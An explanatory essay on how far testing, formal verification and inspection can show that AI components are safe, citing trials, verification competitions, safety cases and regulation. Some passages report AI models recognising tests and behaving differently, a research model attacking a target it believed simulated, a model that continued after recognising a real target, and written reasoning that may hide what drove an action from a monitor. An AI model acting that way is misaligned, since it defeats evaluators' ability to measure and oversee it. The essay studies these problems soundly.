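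Information can also leak through the developers, even if the questions stay secret. A component with an error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the developers make 20 versions with the same error rate and try each on the same 300 tests, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If they report only the version that passed, their customers will think they have good evidence for a rate below 1 per cent.

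Evaluators can reduce both problems by writing new questions after training has finished, keeping them private and using them only once. Driving on public roads offers some protection, because developers cannot train a system on traffic that has not happened yet. A recorded crash offers none once the developers have worked on it. For example, Uber's repaired software detected the woman in the Tempe recording in good time, but the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that crash.

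### Models that recognise a test

Advanced language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, for example because the prompt describes an unlikely situation or the files contain obviously invented names. If a model then behaves differently, the test does not show how it will behave in service. The model may have learned to be more cautious when a prompt looks artificial, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

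Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one case in 100 when it treats the situation as real, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 98 per cent of tests. It will fail about one test in 5,000, so it has a 55 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. Engineers would then claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the real rate in service is one in 100, ten times higher than that limit. More tests would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model fails in tests.

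Recognising a test can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, as well as safer. In Anthropic's security tests, the research model attacked its target while treating it as part of a simulation, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Evaluators can build tests from real tasks, with real file names and ordinary interruptions, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also check its written reasoning for any mention of a possible test, although a model may respond to the clues without mentioning them. Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem more directly, but by then a failure can harm someone. A camera that detects pedestrians is a much simpler case, since it would normally treat a test track differently from a street only because the two look different.

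### Whether software failures are random

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for software. Metal parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but a program's faults don't change with use, and it fails whenever the circumstances that trigger them recur. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety as if failures were random is infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design mistakes that cause them. She considers the method even less suitable for machine learning, because such systems are so complex and their behaviour is harder to predict. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence about software, but aviation's DO-178C says the available methods don't give results that deserve confidence.

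Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but explain that its failures can still look random because its environment supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. Nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini add that people who want to replace statistics with better engineering practices still have to show that those practices make accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability.

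The objection is strongest where the chance of failure changes over time, as with the leap day. It doesn't strengthen claims based on testing, because if the statistical assumptions are wrong, a long run without failures may be even weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests. Khlaaf is right that a failure rate doesn't help engineers find a fault. But a rate is a natural way to describe an image classifier, because its designers accept a certain share of errors from the start. They can estimate that share by sampling, provided the sample matches how the classifier is used.

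The lowest failure rate that engineers can justify for software depends on how much evidence they can collect about the particular system. Some writers have cited Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper for a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed one, and they call it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system and to the software that runs air traffic control.

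### When matching a person is enough

Many AI components don't need to be nearly as reliable as an airliner's controls. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating in situations where a surgeon could not.

Trials can provide good evidence at such error rates. Suppose radiologists misread 5 per cent of a certain kind of scan, and AI support would reduce that to 4 per cent. A trial with about 6,700 scans in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, was large enough to show that AI-supported breast screening was no worse than standard reading.

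If a trial can't show whether a system is safe enough, an organisation can introduce it gradually and watch the results. For driverless cars, the risk of learning this way is modest if they are already about as safe as human drivers. About three people would die over 275 million miles, the same number as if people had driven those journeys. If the cars were twice as dangerous, there would be about three extra deaths, and the company could limit the harm by starting with a few cars and stopping if injuries exceeded the expected number. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that the cars might improve faster this way and save more lives overall, but warns that public anger after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

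Monitored deployment works only if people learn of failures soon enough to act. A crash is obvious, but a hospital may not learn for months that its software overlooked a tumour. The first failure must also be small enough to accept. A driverless taxi's mistake usually endangers a few people, whereas one faulty command to a power grid could leave a city without power.

A human benchmark also does not help when the AI would replace something more reliable than a person. An airliner's flight control software already fails so rarely that no trial could show a learned replacement to be as reliable, and an airline could not responsibly find out by using it on passenger flights.

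## Whether inspection and proof can fill the gap

Airlines rely on flight control software that no trial could show to be reliable enough, because engineers have also examined how it works. If they could examine a learned component as thoroughly, the limits of testing would matter much less. The argument that they cannot runs as follows:

1. Testing alone cannot show that failures are as rare as the strictest requirements demand.
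2. Conventional software makes up the difference because engineers understand its design.
3. Engineers cannot understand a learned component in the same way.
4. A learned component therefore cannot earn the same confidence by the same route.

The rule of three supports, for every kind of software, the premise about testing, but the other two premises can be challenged. Mathematical proof or close inspection might give engineers the understanding they lack, and conventional software may depend less on understanding than the argument assumes. The conclusion also does not rule out other approaches, such as putting a guard around the component.

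### How understanding a design reduces testing

Bloomfield and Rushby roughly estimate how much understanding a system's design adds to the evidence from running it. If engineers have examined a system closely enough to be 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about another 10n hours without a failure. An observer who knows nothing about the design has only an even chance of seeing another n hours without a failure.

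Suppose a new aircraft system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, and engineers test it for 10,000. An observer who knows only the test results should give it a 10,000 / (10,000 + 100,000), or 9 per cent, chance of getting through the year without a failure, but the engineers can expect it to succeed. If it does, that year's experience supports flying more aircraft for a longer period, and so on through the life of the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. They accept that it exposes the earliest passengers to more risk than later ones, and that it works only while conditions stay much the same.

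The 95 per cent figure is a judgement that depends on whether reviewers can trace the code back to its requirements. They cannot do this for a typical neural network, because no requirement explains why a particular learned number is 0.37 instead of 0.41. Without that earlier confidence, the network's developers are in the same position as the uninformed observer.

### What a proof about a neural network establishes

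Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input in a range. The best-known example is *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 small neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The advice is either that the aircraft is clear of conflict or that it should turn.

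Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Such a property has the form:

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set Y

A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in the specified set X whose output lies outside the permitted set Y. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific case to repair. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the outputs stay within Y for an unlimited number of inputs, without sampling.

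The search is difficult because of the simple function inside each unit of the network, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network with one input, two such units and one output shows the problem:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method uses the fact that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, but this proves only that y is at most 2. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the tighter bound. If x is positive, h₂ is zero and y equals x, and if x is negative, h₁ is zero and y equals −x, so y cannot exceed 1 in either case.

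Each additional unit can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so in the worst case a tool would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Their tool still worked because it could ignore many of the units, and it handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. The best current tools calculate bounds quickly and split a case only where the bounds are too loose.

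### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a time limit of just under two minutes. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and some never finished. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 problems of all kinds, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

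An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 learned numbers, and proofs remain hard for larger networks. One set of problems for proof tools used six image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to make proofs possible. The tools had to prove that no small change to a picture would alter the classifier's correct answer. With 1,000 seconds per picture, the winning tool ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 pictures overall, and on 14 per cent for the most difficult network.

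These classifiers also lose a lot of accuracy. One of them allowed for changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, the limit in RobustBench's main test. It classified 57 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that 35 per cent would stay correct under every permitted change. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison classified 75 per cent of similar pictures correctly under the standard attacks. The models differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much performance developers may have to sacrifice for a proof.

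The competition included a classifier with 138 million learned numbers, although some of the problems on it changed only a single pixel. The organisers of the problem set for an object detector, which a self-driving car needs, replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and used pictures 52 pixels square. In 2025 the National Academies judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models, and considered it infeasible to scale existing methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

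Verification tools are software too, and they sometimes give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. An unfinished newcomer made 955 such errors, and the winner made one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code.

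Anyone relying on a proof for an aircraft would want to check it without trusting the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal, which would require tools to output each proof for separate checking. They also note that many methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so an answer very close to a limit can change when the network runs.

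### Why "there is a pedestrian" resists proof

Engineers can write "the intruder is more than a certain distance away" as an inequality because distance is one of the network's inputs. Some other critical tasks have this advantage. One set of competition problems used networks that predict how to run a power grid. The property to prove, that voltages and power flows would stay within acceptable limits, came from the physics of the grid.

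The input to a pedestrian detector is a long list of colour values, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the lists that show a person. Researchers therefore usually prove something else, called local robustness. They take a picture x that the network has already classified and prove that:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, then f(x′) = f(x)

A proof of robustness shows that the tiny malicious changes to an image that fool ordinary networks won't change this network's output. But Bloomfield and Rushby object that a safety case needs accurate perception, which is a different property from robustness. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof may only establish that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

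A picture of the next street will not be within ε of any picture the engineers have checked. They can report the share of test pictures for which they have a proof, but that share is an estimate from a sample, so it has the same limits as ordinary accuracy measured by testing.

The National Academies note that changes in weather are also hard to express as limits on colour values. They suggest training a second network to generate altered pictures, such as foggy versions of a scene, and then proving that the detector works on every picture this network can produce. The competition includes a simple version of this with slanted handwritten digits. But the proof's value would depend on how well the generator reproduces real conditions, and realistic fog is no easier to define formally than a pedestrian.

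The same difficulty arises with language. In the competition's problems about medical chatbots, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verification tool then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer for all values of those numbers within a box around known rewordings of the sentence. A patient may phrase the question so that it falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

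### What inspection can show

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Researchers can highlight the parts of a picture that led to an answer, or identify the training examples that influenced it. The National Academies compare both methods to debuggers, the programs that help programmers find mistakes, and warn that they take a lot of labour.

Newer work links concepts to particular clusters of units inside a network. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this work still "some way from the understanding required for assurance". Suppose engineers find a cluster that responds to pedestrians, and the car no longer brakes for pedestrians when they switch the cluster off. That is good evidence that the network uses the cluster. The engineers would still have to test whether the cluster responds to a person carrying a mattress. They would also have to account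 for the rest of the network to rule out that another part can override the cluster.

Inspection is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. Small models can be an exception, since a doctor can look through every curve in Caruana's pneumonia model. Tools have also proved some properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The premise that engineers cannot understand learned components is therefore too broad, though it holds for the large networks that perceive traffic or write text.

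Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal problems that the actions alone would not. Anthropic's investigators learned from such text that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target and continued. But the written reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may leave out whatever actually led to the action.

Suppose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would detect 60 per cent of harmful plans, and it finds none in 3,000 independent tasks. By the rule of three, engineers can then claim a rate below one in 1,000 for plans the monitor would detect, and therefore below one in 600 for all harmful plans. The second claim depends on the 60 per cent figure, which they can measure only on harmful plans they already know about and which may change whenever the developer retrains the model. The monitor is still worth having, because if it stopped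 every harmful plan it detected, it would cut harmful actions by more than half.

### Whether an open environment is the real problem

Comparisons between AI and conventional software often set a self-driving car against an autopilot. Unlike the autopilot, the car has learned components, but it also operates in a far less predictable environment. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the difficulty comes from the environment. Developers cannot foresee everything a car will meet in a city, however they build its software.

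They illustrate this with an imagined car that passes a row of parked vehicles, going too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. Its developers never specified that hidden areas might contain people, so the same accident could happen with software made entirely of written rules.

This objection weakens the premise that understanding makes up for the limits of testing. Understanding does so only where engineers can also describe the surroundings. Separating the two differences gives four cases:

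| | Surroundings engineers can describe | Open surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Autopilot: reviewers can check the requirements and the code | Hand-written path prediction in a city: reviewers can check the code, but the requirements have gaps |
| Learned component | ACAS Xu: tools can prove stated properties | Pedestrian recognition: the requirements have gaps, and reviewers cannot read the component |

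A learned component still makes the repair harder in open surroundings. Once the developers know about hidden pedestrians, a programmer can write a rule that limits the car's speed to √(2ad), where d is the distance to the nearest hidden area and a is how hard the car can brake. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and the hidden area is 10 metres away, the limit is about 12 metres per second, less a margin for reaction time. A reviewer can see that the rule applies to every hidden area the car has identified. For a learned component, Nolte and colleagues derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The developers then have to test the network to find out what it learned from them.

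Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI, including the difficulty of showing that a dataset is sufficient, the sensitivity of networks to small changes, and the lack of any explanation for a particular output. These problems often occur alongside the difficulty of specifying the task, because developers tend to turn to machine learning for tasks they cannot specify.

### Whether surprising behaviour is anything new

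Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object more generally to treating AI as an alien technology that needs its own theory of safety. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the accuracy measure used in the Michigan study of the sepsis alarm.) Complex systems have long surprised their designers, and Kroll and colleagues consider AI systems "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", as long as the assessment covers the whole organisation around the software.

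Many of their examples involve no AI. One is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design led people to discount early reports of injuries. Their AI example is a model that chose patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment. Because of inequalities in American health care, less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that predicting cost would produce it.

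The history supports Kroll and colleagues on whole systems. Proving that the cost model predicted costs accurately would not have made it safe, and OpenAI's staff would not have learned from better inspection of the network what their colleagues already knew about agents reaching the internet.

Unexpected behavior is less universal in single components. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that no modern aircraft accident has come from code that failed to meet its requirements, components of the best conventional software seldom behave unexpectedly, but large learned components often do, as in the transcripts with invented text.

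A narrower argument survives both objections. If engineers can neither state a component's task precisely nor inspect how it performs the task, they have little basis for the confidence they would need for a feasible amount of testing to be enough. This currently applies to pedestrian recognition and large language models, but not to every learned component. Better inspection methods could also make it stop applying to some of the components it now covers.

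### Safety cases for AI

AI developers increasingly present their evidence in a safety case, as engineers already do for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence is test results and other facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

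They give several reasons why the traditional form does not fit modern AI:

- Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list all the hazards at the design stage.
- Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so the claim becomes a comparison, such as "no worse than current practice".
- A supplier may update a model without the consent of the organisation that uses it, and the safety case then describes a model that is no longer running.

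Lee and colleagues propose templates for these situations and want safety cases to be updated continuously with new measurements. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake is much less dangerous than in a car or a hospital, so it provides little evidence about whether the templates would be rigorous enough for those settings.

The scenario with the parked vehicles shows how a safety case can reveal its own weakest link. Suppose the developers have added the missing requirement and now claim that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden area. They might support the claim like this:

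| What has to be true | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover hidden pedestrians | Hazard analysis and independent review | A judgement, with no failure rate |
| The car is slow enough to stop | Calculation and review of the written speed rule | Failure less than once in a million encounters |
| The brakes work as assumed | Track tests and service records | Failure less than once in a million encounters |
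| The software detects the pedestrian in time | 3,000 varied scenes without a miss | Failure less than once in 1,000 encounters |

The chance that at least one part fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. For the three parts with figures, that sum is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from detection. A fleet that met ten such pedestrians a day could miss three or four a year without contradicting the evidence. Making the brakes ten times more reliable would hardly change the total. The developers would do better to test many more scenes, or to make the car slow down enough near parked vehicles to allow a second attempt at detection.

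The figure for detection also assumes that the 3,000 scenes resemble the streets where the car will drive. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking such assumptions once the cars are on the road with safety performance indicators, which track lesser claims that support the main one. For example, the safety case might include the claim that the car stays at least one metre away from pedestrians. If the fleet breaks that limit more often than expected, the developers learn that part of their argument is wrong, possibly before anyone is hurt.

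### What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation requires the most insight into a design. Its software standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to trace code to requirements, which works for rules that people write but not for the numbers a model learns. A newer scheme, the Overarching Properties, would let developers argue directly that a system does what its users need and does nothing else that is harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby described it in 2025 as a proposed basis for future US certification. For unmanned aircraft, the industry guideline F3269-17 already endorses guards. In November 2025, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

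Aviation may adopt proof before other fields do. Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft systems, gave the verification competition neural networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One property to prove is that the estimate stays within an expected range for given sensor readings. EASA and Collins had already published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods for learned components.

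Road vehicle regulators rely more on behaviour and less on software design. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually steps in after a defect appears, as it did with Waymo's recalls. The EU requires approval before sale, and its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. Nolte and colleagues point out that it assumes developers have worked out the safety requirements for the whole car, and gives no specific method for connecting them to measures of a network's performance.

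The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices mostly by their performance. It clears most devices after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In December 2024 it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which cover retraining. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Testing for a drop in diagnostic accuracy may be feasible, because diagnostic error rates are far higher than an airliner's failure rate.

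The EU's AI Act adds general duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Nolte and colleagues criticise its definition of an AI system as so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex set of written rules. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

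The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars and aircraft fall largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' rules. A European water company that installs a learned controller in 2027 may run it for months before the high-risk duties begin. Until then, it has to rely on older safety law and its own engineers' judgement.
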